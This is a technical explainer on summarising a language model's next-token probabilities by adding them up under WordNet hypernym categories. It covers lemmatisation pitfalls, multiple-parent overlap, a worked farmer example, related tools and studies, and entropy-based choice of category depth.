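# Grouping a Language Model's Word Predictions by WordNet Hypernyms, and Where Such Groupings Mislead

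## What is being grouped, and what is a hypernym?

Hypernym grouping summarises the words that a language model predicts. A researcher looks up each predicted word in a hierarchy of categories, follows the links upward from specific terms to general ones ("pug", "dog", "animal"), and adds up the probabilities of the words under each general term. This reduces thousands of small probabilities to a few totals, such as one for animals and one for people. The general term in each link is called a hypernym and the specific term a hyponym, so "animal" is a hypernym of "dog". A hierarchy of these "is-a" links is called a taxonomy. The usual choice for English is WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985.

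### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model processes and predicts text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, has more than 250,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution.

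The last step of the computation is short. The model's layers turn the text into a vector *h*, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. For every token *v* the model also holds an unembedding vector *u<sub>v</sub>* of the same length. The product of the two gives the token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(u<sub>v</sub> · h) / Σ<sub>w</sub> exp(u<sub>w</sub> · h)

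The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Two consequences of this formula matter for grouping. Tokens with similar unembedding vectors get similar scores whatever the text, so their probabilities tend to rise and fall together. Every token also gets some probability, however absurd as a continuation, because an exponential is never zero.

Researchers usually deal with so many numbers by printing the ten most likely tokens, but this can make a category of words look less likely than it is. Suppose the text is "She ran down the lane, chased by a", and the model gives "man" 15 per cent and "dog" 14 per cent. Another 22 per cent is shared by "bull", "goose", "hound", "wolf" and about two hundred other animal words, none with more than 2 per cent. The list has "man" at the top and perhaps three animals below it, yet the total probability of an animal is 36 per cent, more than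 twice that of "man". Part of the discrepancy arises because near-synonyms such as "dog" and "hound" split probability that a reader would give to a single answer. The rest comes from words that are each too unlikely to make the list.

### Where the word lists come from

The model's output distribution is the obvious thing to group, and its numbers are easy to interpret. But researchers also read words out of a model's intermediate layers to see how a prediction forms. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest tool for this, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the output formula to it as if the model had already finished. In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, later ones produced words of the right grammatical kind, and the layers after those produced something close to the final answer. One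 test passage came from the GPT-3 paper's abstract. After the words "we train GPT-3, an", the early predictions for the next token included "enormous" and "massive".

The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and of one small model from Meta, the lens's top word was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently overweighted some tokens. At most layers its average distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large model of one family. Their replacement, the tuned lens, corrects each layer with a linear map plus a constant, trained to bring the read-out as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Such bias in a lens also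 distorts groupings. If a lens overweights a few dozen food words, the total for food will be large at layer after layer, and this error will look like a finding about the model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces lists with a different meaning. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in that layer's vector would alter the final layer's vector at the same and later positions in the text, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying an intermediate vector by *J* and applying the usual output steps gives a score for every token. The top words are those that the internal state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. According to the paper, they are neither simple repeats of the input nor predictions of the next token. When Anthropic's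 model Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under an instruction to introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

This lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its lists are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers and turn into next-token predictions in the last few. The formula ends in a softmax, so the scores add up to one and look like probabilities. However, a total of 30 per cent for animals in such a list does not estimate how often an animal word will come next.

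### How WordNet is built

Princeton's WordNet, best known in versions 3.0 and 3.1, is no longer under development. Volunteers and researchers publicly maintain a fork of it called Open English Wordnet, whose latest release, dated 31 December 2025, comes in two editions. The 2025 edition has 135,969 words in 107,519 synsets. The larger 2025+ edition has 161,875 words in 120,564 synsets, slightly more than the 117,791 synsets in Princeton 3.1. The editions differ because the editors moved proper nouns into a separate resource, Open English Namenet, and put a curated selection back into the 2025+ edition, according to Open English Wordnet's *Downloads*. Grouping predictions with the plain 2025 edition will therefore leave out most cities and surnames.

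A synset is a set of words that share one sense. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, give the example of "board", which shares one synset with "plank" and another with "committee". A word with several meanings therefore belongs to several synsets. WordNet's editors number a word's senses roughly by frequency, most common first, using counts from a small collection of texts that people had labelled with word senses. Senses that don't appear in those texts come last, in arbitrary order. Nouns average 1.24 senses and verbs 2.17, according to WordNet's *wnstats*.

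Hypernym links run between synsets, so "board" as a piece of lumber and "board" as a committee have different hypernyms. Miller and colleagues linked two synsets where English speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation runs in one direction only and is transitive. A maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so a maple is a plant. Transitivity allows word probabilities to be added up under each hypernym, since any probability that counts towards "tree" must also count towards "plant". Proper nouns are linked as instances. In the terms of WordNet's glossary, *wngloss*, New York is an instance of a city, and an instance never has hyponyms.

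All nouns end up under a single root, "entity". From "pug", a term with nothing below it, the way up is:

pug → dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

This chain has fourteen steps, though "dog" also has a second hypernym, "domestic animal", which gives a shorter path to the top. The chain mixes everyday words with zoological terms, and its upper levels are too broad to be useful. A total for "object", for example, would put pugs together with rocks and teapots. Chains this long are typical of animals and plants, for which the editors included both everyday and scientific terms.

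Verbs have a shallower structure, and their chains in Princeton WordNet rarely run to more than four levels. The is-a link between verbs means "is a manner of". To mumble is to talk in a certain manner, and anyone who nibbles something must also eat it. The chains don't share a single top synset, and McCrae (2025), in *Renovating the Verb Hierarchy of English Wordnet*, counted 540 unconnected pieces in version 3.0. An expert annotator reviewed 730 verb synsets by hand for the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet and brought all verbs under eight top synsets, one of which, "act", covers 93.2 per cent of them.

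This may not have improved the verb categories. McCrae compared the old and new hierarchies with people's ratings of how similar 3,500 pairs of verbs are. The share of pairs with no connection fell from 34.2 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but agreement with the ratings barely changed. The correlation went from 0.483 to 0.485 on one measure of distance in the hierarchy, and from 0.487 to 0.473 on another. The choice of edition can still change a result, because the same predicted verbs may fall under hundreds of small headings in one edition and under "act" in the other.

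Adjectives have no hypernyms in Princeton WordNet. The editors arranged them around pairs of opposites such as "wet" and "dry", with "damp" and "drenched" attached to "wet" as similar in meaning. WordNet therefore has no more general term under which to add the probabilities of "enormous" and "massive", the guesses that the logit lens found in GPT-2. Augello and McCrae (2025), in *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models*, tried to supply the missing hypernyms by translating 450 pairs from the Dutch and Polish wordnets, which arrange adjectives in hierarchies. They kept 302 pairs, 40 of them only after choosing a better hypernym. Their two annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed, for example, on whether "rational" is a hypernym of "intelligent". Some of the difficulty seems to lie in adjectives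 themselves, so a future edition of WordNet may not remove it.

WordNet has no entries for function words such as "the", "of" and "and". Miller and colleagues left them out because they assumed that people store them separately, as part of grammar. This is reasonable for a dictionary of concepts, but a model often gives these words a large share of the next-token probability, and a grouping by hypernyms can't assign that share to any group.

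| Part of speech | Synsets in Princeton 3.0 | Hypernym structure |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 82,115 | One hierarchy under "entity", up to about fifteen levels |
| Verbs | 13,767 | 540 unconnected pieces, rarely more than four levels |
| Adjectives | 18,156 | None; clusters around opposites |
| Adverbs | 3,621 | None |
| Function words | 0 | Absent |

BabelNet is a multilingual network that automatically merges WordNet with Wikipedia and other sources, so it covers many names and technical terms that WordNet lacks. Supersenses are broad classes based on the files WordNet's editors used to organize synsets. Every synset belongs to one of the 45 files listed in WordNet's *lexnames*. Of these, 26 hold nouns (noun.animal, noun.food) and 15 hold verbs (verb.motion, verb.weather). The other four sort adjectives and adverbs by grammatical type, so supersenses don't help group "enormous" and "massive"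 by meaning either.

### Describing the output and describing the model

Suppose the animal words in the chase down the lane add up to 36 per cent. A researcher might report that a little over a third of the probability is on animals. This claim about the output is correct if the arithmetic is correct and the researcher picked the right sense for each word, but it does not show how the model arrived at its numbers. A table of word counts could support the same claim. If "dog", "bull" and "goose" each follow "chased by a" often enough in a large library of books, the animal words in the table will also add up to 36 per cent, even though it has no entry for "animal".

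A researcher might instead report that the model is using a category "animal" to make its prediction. The group's total probability can't establish this claim about the model's internal computation. To test it, the researcher could find an internal state that corresponds to the category, change it, and check whether the probabilities of animal words move together, including words that weren't used to find the state. Belrose and colleagues argue that an interpretation of a network should predict what happens when someone intervenes on it, because a probe (a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors) can pick up patterns that have no bearing on the model's performance. To test their tuned lens, they identified the directions in the internal vectors that most influenced it, removed them from the model's own computation, and found that the model's output also tended to depend heavily on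 them. This result supports using the lens to read words from intermediate layers, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses broader categories such as "animal".

The two claims are easiest to confuse when the word list comes from inside the model. Suppose a lens applied to a middle layer lists "dog", "puppy", "leash" and "vet". These words come from the model's internal state, but the category "animal" comes from WordNet's lexicographers at Princeton, who class "leash" as an artefact and "vet" as a person. A report that the model is thinking about animals would therefore add a category that the lens did not list. The headings "pets" and "things to do with dogs" would each cover all four words. The words' scores are the same under every heading, so they cannot show which heading, if any, corresponds to something in the model.

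## How is a list of predicted words turned into totals per category?

A category total is the summed probability of all the predicted words that fall under one WordNet category. The program that computes it is short. Most of the difficulty is in matching each token to the right place in WordNet, because a word can be dropped or misplaced at every step.

### From tokens to categories

The researcher starts with the next-token distribution for one text and usually keeps only the most likely tokens, perhaps a few hundred. The researcher should also note the combined probability of the discarded tokens, since any of them might belong to a category of interest.

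The program then combines tokens into words. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "dog" and "Dog", but the program counts them as one word and adds their probabilities. A token may also be only the start of a word, as "chick" is in "chicken", and then the model has to predict more tokens before the word is clear.

WordNet lists "dog" but not "dogs", so the next step reduces each word to its lemma, or dictionary form. NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, does this with a function named Morphy, which strips endings by rule and uses lists of exceptions. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows it turning "churches" into "church" and "abaci" into "abacus". Morphy also depends on the part of speech specified, so it returns "deny" for "denied" as a verb and nothing for "denied" as a noun. Once "dog" and "dogs" count as one lemma, the grouping no longer shows whether the model predicted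 the singular or the plural.

The program now looks up the lemma's synsets. For "dog", NLTK returns eight. The first is the animal, the next six are other nouns, including a frankfurter and an andiron (a metal support for logs in a fireplace), and the last is a verb meaning to chase. Choosing among senses is a separate problem, so we assume for now that someone has picked one sense for each word by hand.

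Even then, the lookup can go badly wrong. In *Language Model Pretraining with Lexical Semantic Relations*, Mircea (2023) mapped a language model's vocabulary to WordNet through NLTK. The lookup returned indium, Indiana and inch for the token "in". For "cat", it returned computerized tomography and the cat-o'-nine-tails, which made "whip" one of the token's hypernyms. The error with "in" is more dangerous for category totals. Although WordNet leaves out function words, the probability of "in", which is often large, can still be counted under "chemical element" or "unit of length".

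Mircea dealt with this by filtering out tokens of one or two letters, word pieces, tokens containing digits and a standard list of function words. The thesis kept only nouns, and removed five noun categories that had looked especially noisy on inspection: quantity, motive, shape, relation and process. An earlier version of the filter also dropped three-letter tokens, but this removed too many important concepts ("dog" and "cat" would both have gone). Anyone who groups predictions needs a filter of this kind, and its rules belong in the write-up because they affect the totals.

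The program follows every hypernym link from the chosen synset up to the top and collects the synsets along the way. For "dog" it finds fourteen, from "canine" and "domestic animal" up to "entity". NLTK's function leaves out the starting synset, so the program has to add it. Otherwise the total for "dog" would include "corgi" and "pug" but not the word "dog".

The last step is the addition. Let P(w) be the probability of word *w* after joining and lemmatising, s(w) its one synset, and A(s) the set that contains *s* and everything above it. The category total for a category *c* is then

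T(c) = Σ<sub>w : c ∈ A(s(w))</sub> P(w)

The sum includes every word that names *c* or has *c* somewhere above it. A(s) is a set, so each word counts once towards *c* even if several routes lead there. A program can easily get this wrong by adding a word's probability once per route. "Dog" has two routes to "animal", so its probability would be counted twice.

Some probability will remain that the program could not place. When the grouping covers only nouns, the unplaced share is

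U = 1 − T(entity)

because every noun ends up under "entity". U mixes together tokens that nobody looked up, words that are missing from WordNet, and words that WordNet contains but gives no hypernym. These have different remedies, so it helps to report them separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads "The farmer fed the" and predicts the next word. The probabilities in this example are made up, but the WordNet paths are real. One of the predicted words is "chicken", which here means the bird. Open English Wordnet and Princeton's version both list the meat first (Open English Wordnet defines it as "the flesh of a chicken used for food"), so a program that took the first sense would classify the word as food.

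| Predicted word | Probability | Path upward in WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal; also domestic animal → animal |
| chicken | 0.18 | domestic fowl → gallinaceous bird → bird → vertebrate → chordate → animal |
| horse | 0.14 | equine → odd-toed ungulate → ungulate → placental mammal, then as for "dog" |
| cat | 0.10 | feline → carnivore → placental mammal, then as for "dog" |
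| baby | 0.06 | child → juvenile → person |
| hungry | 0.05 | none |
| fire | 0.04 | happening → event |
| all other tokens | 0.13 | not looked up |

Readers can check these paths with free tools. Wn, a Python library for wordnets, prints both routes for "dog", and a tutorial notebook, *nlpa nltk wordnet.ipynb*, prints the one for "cat". The online dictionary HyperDic shows the first step for the two farm animals, from "horse" to "equine" in the entry *equus caballus* and from "chicken" to "domestic fowl" in the entry *gallus gallus*.

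Adding up the words gives these totals:

| Category | Words | Total |
|---|---|---|
| animal | dog, chicken, horse, cat | 0.72 |
| person | baby | 0.06 |
| event | fire | 0.04 |
| unplaced, no hypernym | hungry | 0.05 |
| unplaced, not looked up | all other tokens | 0.13 |

The model gives "dog" only 30 per cent, but it gives animal words at least 72 per cent in total. That total could be as high as 85 per cent if every token in the remainder were an animal. A researcher can narrow this range by looking up more tokens. Leaving out the unplaced words and rescaling the rest to 100 per cent gives 0.72 / 0.82, or 88 per cent. This is the share of animals among the words that could be placed, and it is above the 85 per cent maximum for the original distribution.

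The totals leave out "hungry" because adjectives have no hypernyms in WordNet, but its probability could belong under "person" or "animal". If the sentence ends there, the farmer fed hungry people, and a reader would count the word under "person", nearly doubling that total to 0.11. If the sentence continues with "hungry calves", the farmer fed animals. The total of 0.72 for "animal" is only the probability that the next word names an animal. The probability that the farmer fed an animal may be higher, since an adjective can come before the noun.

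"Fire" is a milder problem. WordNet's first sense is the destructive event, as in a house fire, but a farmer who feeds a fire is maintaining a process of combustion. Using the combustion sense would change the heading of the table's third row from "event" to "process", but wouldn't change the totals for animals and people.

The same run of the program also gives totals for every other synset along the paths: 0.78 for "organism", 0.54 for "mammal", 0.40 for "carnivore" and 0.18 for "bird". All are correct, though few readers would use a category like "carnivore" to describe this sentence. Which totals to report depends on how general the categories should be. The total for "mammal" leaves out "baby", which a biologist would include, bringing it to 0.60. University of Hamburg's *Synset omw.9827683-n*, which reproduces the WordNet entry, defines a baby as "a very young child", and WordNet's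 editors placed children under "person", which is beside "animal" under "organism".

### Words with more than one parent

A WordNet synset can have more than one parent, so WordNet is a graph, although people often describe it as a tree. Wn lists two routes from "dog" to "entity", one of thirteen steps through "canine" and one of eight through "domestic animal", and they meet at "animal". "Person" also has two parents, "organism" and "causal agent", and every word for a kind of person inherits both.

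In the farmer example, two of the categories directly below "animal" are "chordate" (animals with a backbone or a similar structure) and "domestic animal". All four animals are chordates, so "chordate" gets 0.72. "Domestic animal" gets the 0.30 from "dog". Both totals are correct, but they add up to 1.02, which is more than the 0.72 for "animal" and more than any probability can be. This happens because both totals include the 0.30 for "dog".

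Only the dog counts as a domestic animal, which looks wrong to a human reader because the sentence is about a farm, and a horse and a chicken are as domestic as a dog. But WordNet's editors gave "horse" the single parent "equine", and "chicken" leads up through "domestic fowl" to birds without passing "domestic animal". They created two synsets for "cat". The general one, which also covers wildcats, has only "feline" above it, while "domestic cat", one level further down, links to "domestic animal". A model that predicts the plain word "cat" therefore adds nothing to that category. ConceptNet's *domestic animal*, a page from a semantic network that merges WordNet with other resources, shows this gap. The kinds of domestic animal it takes from WordNet include dog, domestic cat, stray and stocker (a young animal kept for fattening), while horse, chicken, sheep and cow appear only as related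 terms.

So the total for "domestic animal" depends on which second links the editors happened to add. This probably affects categories that describe what a thing is used for, or how it lives among people, more than biological ones, because every animal has a biological path.

There are three ways to deal with the overlap. The simplest is to allow it, as the formula above does, and warn readers that totals for neighbouring categories can't be added together. The second is to keep only one parent for each node, which turns the graph into a tree. The third is to divide a word's probability among its parents, so that half the probability of "dog" goes to "canine" and half to "domestic animal". The table shows the totals each method gives for the same predictions.

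| Category | Allow overlap | Keep only "canine" | Keep only "domestic animal" | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| domestic animal | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| carnivore | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| mammal | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| chordate | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| animal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| chordate + domestic animal | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Keeping only one parent makes the totals add up, which a pie chart or any other picture of parts and wholes requires, but the choice of parent can change a result severely. If "dog" is kept only under "domestic animal", it no longer counts as a mammal, and the total for mammals falls from 0.54 to 0.24. Researchers can also make this choice without noticing. The loop in *nlpa nltk wordnet.ipynb* climbs from "cat" by taking the first hypernym at each step. This is harmless for "cat", but the same loop applied to "dog"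 would ignore one of its parents, and which one would depend on the order in which the software returns them.

Splitting also makes the totals add up, but they are no longer probabilities of anything. A total of 0.39 for "mammal" includes only half the probability of "dog", even though every dog is a mammal. The result also depends on how many links the editors drew. If a future edition gave "dog" a third parent, the totals for "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal" would all drop, even if the model stayed the same.

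Allowing overlap seems the best default, because each total is then still the probability that the next word is one of the words under that heading. For a chart, researchers can often avoid overlap by choosing headings above the point where the routes meet. "Animal", "person" and "event" don't overlap in the farmer example, and the number of parents "dog" has doesn't affect their totals. If the headings have to be lower, keeping one parent is acceptable as long as the researcher chooses it in advance and publishes the choice.

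### Letting a model choose the parent

In *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, Hristov (2025) counted 1,421 synsets in Princeton WordNet 3.0 with two or more hypernyms. That is under 2 per cent of the noun synsets, but some are for common words such as "water" and "potato", and others, such as "dog" and "person", pass their hypernyms on to every synset below them. In 2023, Hristov and Svetla Koeva had chosen one hypernym for each of these synsets by hand. The 2025 study tested whether language models would make the same choices.

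The experiment left out 77 synsets for which the manual study had introduced an entirely new hypernym, and five more that served as examples in the prompts. For each of the remaining 1,339, a model read the words and definitions of the synset and its hypernyms, and had to answer with the identifier of the best hypernym. Hristov ran four small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4) with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each did the task with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt.

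The models matched the manual choice between 45 and 54 per cent of the time. For a synset with two hypernyms, a random choice would match it half the time. The models agreed with each other more often, in 53 to 72 per cent of cases without an example in the prompt and 64 to 78 per cent with one. With one example, all four models agreed on 47.9 per cent of the synsets, but even this agreement did not predict the manual choice, which they matched on 25.2 per cent of all synsets and differed from on 22.8 per cent.

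Hristov suggests that the models resemble each other because their training data overlap and very probably include WordNet itself, while a human annotator brings other knowledge. Another explanation is that many of these questions have no single right answer. The five examples in the prompts make this plausible. An altar boy is both an acolyte and a boy, and the manual study kept "boy". A potato is a starchy food, a root vegetable and a member of the nightshade family, and the study kept "solanaceous vegetable", meaning a vegetable of the nightshade family. Water is a food, a plant nutrient and a liquid, and the study kept "liquid". Each choice is defensible, but someone with a different purpose would choose differently. A researcher measuring how much probability a model gives to food and drink would want "water" under "food", but the manual tree removes it from that category.

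The study has no second human annotator, so it is unclear how often two people would agree. If they also matched only about half the time, the models' scores would be weak evidence of the models' ability. Larger models might match the manual choices more often, particularly if the prompt explained the principle behind those choices. For now, a model's choice of parent is one more arbitrary rule for turning the graph into a tree. Hristov instead recommends that people review the cases where every model disagrees with the manual answer.

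### Asking a model to name the category

One could also skip the lookup and ask a model what kind of thing a word refers to. Mircea's thesis tested this on a large scale, though with older models. Its dataset, HypCC, draws 17,556 pairs of words from WordNet and consists of sentences with a gap, such as "In the context of hypernymy, a daisy is a type of ___". The model has to fill in the general term (the hypernym) in 5,217 prompts and the specific term (the hyponym) in 4,115.

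The models did poorly. They belonged to the BERT family, which Google started in 2018, and were trained to fill in hidden words in a text. RoBERTa Large, the best of those tested without further training, ranked the expected hypernym first only 5.3 per cent of the time and in its top five 17 per cent of the time. Often a model just repeated the word in the prompt, as in "a daisy is a type of daisy". BERT Large did this on half of the hypernym prompts.

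The score is low partly because HypCC accepts only direct hypernyms, so a model that calls a daisy a plant gets no credit if WordNet has "flower" in between. The wording of the prompts may also have lowered it, since few ordinary texts contain the phrase "in the context of hypernymy".

Mircea also trained two versions of a BERT-style model from scratch, one in the usual way and one, named Balaur, with an extra objective that pushed its internal vectors to reflect WordNet's relations. Balaur gave more sensible categories. When asked what a church is a type of, the ordinary version put 75 per cent on "church" and about 1 per cent each on "structure" and "building", with "religion" ahead of both. Balaur put 27 per cent on "church", 21 per cent on "building" and 16 per cent on "structure". For a volcano, Balaur gave "mountain" 13 per cent, while the ordinary version's next predictions after "volcano"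 itself were "lava", "cone", "rock" and "eruption", which are associated with volcanoes but don't name a category they belong to. A model can evidently predict words associated with a noun while putting very little probability on the noun's category.

The thesis then trained both versions further on the hypernym prompts and examined the remaining mistakes. It measured these with the class intrusion rate, which is the proportion of a model's ten most likely answers that are wrong for the given prompt but right for another prompt in HypCC. A class is an answer word in the dataset. For example, if the expected answer for "daisy" is "flower", then "metal" is an intruder provided that it is the answer to another prompt. "Garden" is wrong but not an intruder if no prompt has it as an answer.

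The rate was already above one half and rose as training went on. Mircea checked by hand whether the intruders were correct but indirect hypernyms, such as "plant" for "daisy", and found that they usually weren't. The more often a word was the answer in the dataset, the more often it intruded. Mircea concludes that the models had trouble telling apart prompts that differ in a single word, so they mixed up what they had learned from them and favored the most common answers.

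The design of the test may have added to the effect. To check that the models could generalise, the thesis split the data so that no hypernym appeared in both the training and test sets. The correct answers in the test had therefore never been correct answers in training, and the model had just been trained on thousands of examples to predict other words, so some intrusion was bound to occur.

The table of totals shows how much of a prediction falls outside a WordNet category. For "The farmer fed the", it gives 0.06 for people, 0.04 for events, and so on. The rate does not measure this, although its name might suggest it does. The finding does show a risk in replacing the lookup with the model's own answers. If common category words displace rarer ones, groups with everyday names will collect words that don't belong to them, and their totals will be too high. Today's much larger models would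 surely do better on such prompts than BERT did, but someone who uses them as classifiers should still check whether they put too many words under common headings.

### Existing tools

There seems to be little ready-made software for this procedure. NLTK and Wn handle the WordNet lookups, but neither takes a model's probabilities as input, so the researcher has to write the code that combines the probabilities with the lookups. Both libraries can also find the nearest ancestor that two synsets share, which is useful for labeling a small group of words. For "dog" and "cat", NLTK gives "carnivore". Adding "horse" changes the shared ancestor to "placental mammal", and adding "chicken" as well changes it to "vertebrate".

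The closest thing to a finished tool is *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024), a web-based program for exploring and steering the text that a language model writes. It is built around beam search, which generates text by keeping a fixed number of the most likely sequences at each step and dropping the others. The program draws the resulting tree of possible continuations, labels each branch with its probability, and adds a map of the text's topics.

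To make this map, generAItor extracts keywords from the tree and uses an online service, Babelfy, to choose the sense of each one from its context. It then looks up the sense in BabelNet. Like WordNet, BabelNet keeps nouns and verbs in separate hierarchies, so the program first replaces each keyword with the nouns closest to it. This lets verbs and adjectives appear on the map, but it treats them as nouns.

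From there the program climbs the hypernym links. Many synsets in BabelNet carry a label for their subject area, and when the program reaches one without a label, it stops and attaches the synset to the most similar area. This keeps headings such as "object" and "entity" off the map. The program then reduces the result to four layers (domains, subdomains, synsets and keywords) in which every item has exactly one parent. "Dog", for instance, goes under "Animal", and "Animal" under "Biology". The user chooses which layer to view. The map is a Voronoi treemap, which divides an area into irregular cells and each of these into smaller ones.

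Unlike a set of category totals, generAItor's map gives a keyword one cell for each place in the tree where the keyword occurs. Spinner and colleagues describe no step that passes a word's probability to the map, and they don't state what a cell's size represents. The map is therefore best read as a record of which words occur and how often. The probabilities are shown on the branches of the tree.

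For example, if the program keeps three sequences at each step, the tree continues "The farmer fed the" with "dog", "chicken" and "horse". Each gets a cell under "Animal", although "dog" is more than twice as likely as "horse". "Cat" and "baby" are missing. As the text grows, later keywords join the same map, so it soon describes the topics of a passage rather than the choice at a single point. This suits its purpose, since a newspaper writer in the demonstration uses it to see that an article about the United States covers society, politics, places and feelings.

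Another function of generAItor comes closer to grouping predictions. When the user wants to replace a word, the program hides it, asks BERT for the 200 most likely substitutes, and sorts these by subject area. In the demonstration, the text generator, GPT-2, keeps writing that the USA is a nation of immigrants. The program offers alternatives under headings that include "Person", "Society" and "Politics", and the user picks "democracy" from "Politics". Spinner and colleagues explain that 200 suggestions would otherwise be impossible to show compactly, and the procedure in this report groups words for the same reason. However, the suggestions come from BERT, not from the model writing the text, and the program assigns them to subject areas by comparing vectors instead of following hypernym links.

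Spinner and colleagues tested the program with two small groups. Six people without a background in language models spent 15 to 25 minutes repeating the newspaper task. All six found the program easy to use, and participants said the suggested replacements helped them find new ideas. Four computational linguists used a different mode, which shows several trees side by side, to investigate how two models with 3 billion parameters handled negation and social bias. This mode can mark words from lists such as male and female occupations, which is a simple form of grouping by category. Two linguists rarely used the lists, and the other two ignored them.

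Participants in these sessions could operate the program and liked parts of it. The sessions did not test the topic map by itself, and nobody checked whether its categories were correct or whether it helped users understand a model's predictions. With ten participants and no comparison group, such tests would hardly have been possible.

One of the linguists objected that when the probabilities are nearly flat, showing only the top few words is misleading because it hides others that are almost as likely. The participant asked to see "the distribution across the top 500 or whatever, maybe weighted by probability". Category totals could help here, since a list of 500 words would be hard to read, but their probabilities summed under a dozen headings would fit on the screen. The topic map in generAItor can't provide this view because it draws only words that beam search has already kept.

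## How general should the categories be?

The totals in the farmer example are correct at every level of generality, including "bird" and "organism", so the researcher has to choose which ones to report. The total for "entity" is useless as a summary because it only measures how much of the prediction the program could place in WordNet. The most specific categories each hold a single word, so their totals just repeat the original list.

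A cut is a set of headings that puts every classified word under exactly one of them. "Animal", "person" and "event" form a cut for the six nouns in the farmer example, and so do "carnivore", "ungulate", "bird", "person" and "event". "Mammal" and "carnivore" can't both belong to one cut, because "dog" would fall under both. A cut can be more specific in some parts of the hierarchy than in others, for example by separating birds from carnivores while keeping all events together.

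### What a cut discards

Entropy gives a measure of how much a cut loses. The entropy of a distribution is the average number of bits it takes to say which outcome occurred, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question:

H(word) = −Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) log<sub>2</sub> P(w)

When every word has exactly one heading, the word determines the heading, and the entropy splits into two parts:

H(word) = H(category) + Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) H(word | c)

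The entropy of the next word equals H(category), the entropy of the headings' totals, plus the average entropy of the words under each heading, weighted by the heading's total. The second term is the information that the headings leave out. The identity fails for overlapping headings such as "chordate" and "domestic animal", because their totals don't form a distribution.

When the six placed nouns in the farmer example are rescaled to add up to one, "animal" has a probability of 0.878. Among the animals, "dog" has 0.417, "chicken" 0.250, "horse" 0.194 and "cat" 0.139, which gives an entropy of 1.881 bits. The coarse cut therefore loses 0.878 × 1.881 = 1.652 bits in total, since "person" and "event" contain one word each and add nothing to the loss.

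| Cut | Headings | Bits kept | Bits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 1 | 0 | 2.305 |
| animal, person, event | 3 | 0.653 | 1.652 |
| carnivore, ungulate, bird, person, event | 5 | 1.909 | 0.396 |
| the six words themselves | 6 | 2.305 | 0 |

The general categories discard 72 per cent of the information and the specific ones discard 17 per cent, but the specific ones sort six words into five groups, which hardly shortens the list.

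Entropy alone can't determine how general the categories should be, because splitting a category never increases the information discarded. Entropy also ignores meaning. Grouping "baby" with "fire" would discard only 0.118 bits, compared with 0.396 for grouping "dog" and "cat" under "carnivore", because "baby" and "fire" have little combined probability. Using WordNet's categories rules out such groups, but the researcher still has to decide how much information to give up for a shorter table.

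Even when grouping loses little information, it can hide something the reader needs. After "The farmer milked the", a model might put nearly all its animal probability on "cow". The heading "animal" would then lose almost no information for someone who knows the model's probabilities, since they could guess the word, but a reader who sees only "animal, 0.9" doesn't know those probabilities. Printing the most likely word beside each heading solves most of this problem.

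### Depth and rarity

The simplest method is to cut every path at the same distance from the root. If "entity" is level one, then level six is "organism" for all four animals in the farmer example. The path to "fire" is entity → abstraction → psychological feature → event → happening → fire, so level six is the word itself. For "baby", level six is either "organism" or "child", depending on which parent of "person" the program follows. Cutting at level six would therefore give "fire" its own category but group dogs with all other organisms. Dogs and chickens first separate at level ten, into "mammal" and "bird", which is four levels past the end of the path to "fire".

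According to *Nouns in WordNet* (1990), the noun hierarchy seldom exceeds a dozen levels, so "pug", at level fifteen, is unusually deep. Resnik observed in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995) that some parts of a taxonomy, such as biology, are much denser than others. A single link may cover a small difference in meaning (rabbit ears are a kind of television antenna) or a large one (phytoplankton is a living thing). The number of links above a word therefore reflects how many intermediate terms exist in its field more than how specific the word is.

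Resnik proposed measuring specificity by rarity. If p(c) is the probability that a noun in ordinary text belongs to category *c*, the information content of the category is

IC(c) = −log<sub>2</sub> p(c)

Resnik estimated p(c) from a million words of American English, counting each noun towards every category above it. "Entity" covers every noun, so its information content is zero. Information content then stays the same or rises as the categories get more specific.

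Information content was used to measure how similar two words are, but it can also determine where to cut the hierarchy. The researcher follows each path down from the root and stops at the first category whose members make up less than, say, 5 per cent of nouns in ordinary text. Long chains of biological terms then do no harm, because a link that barely changes the frequency also barely changes the information content.

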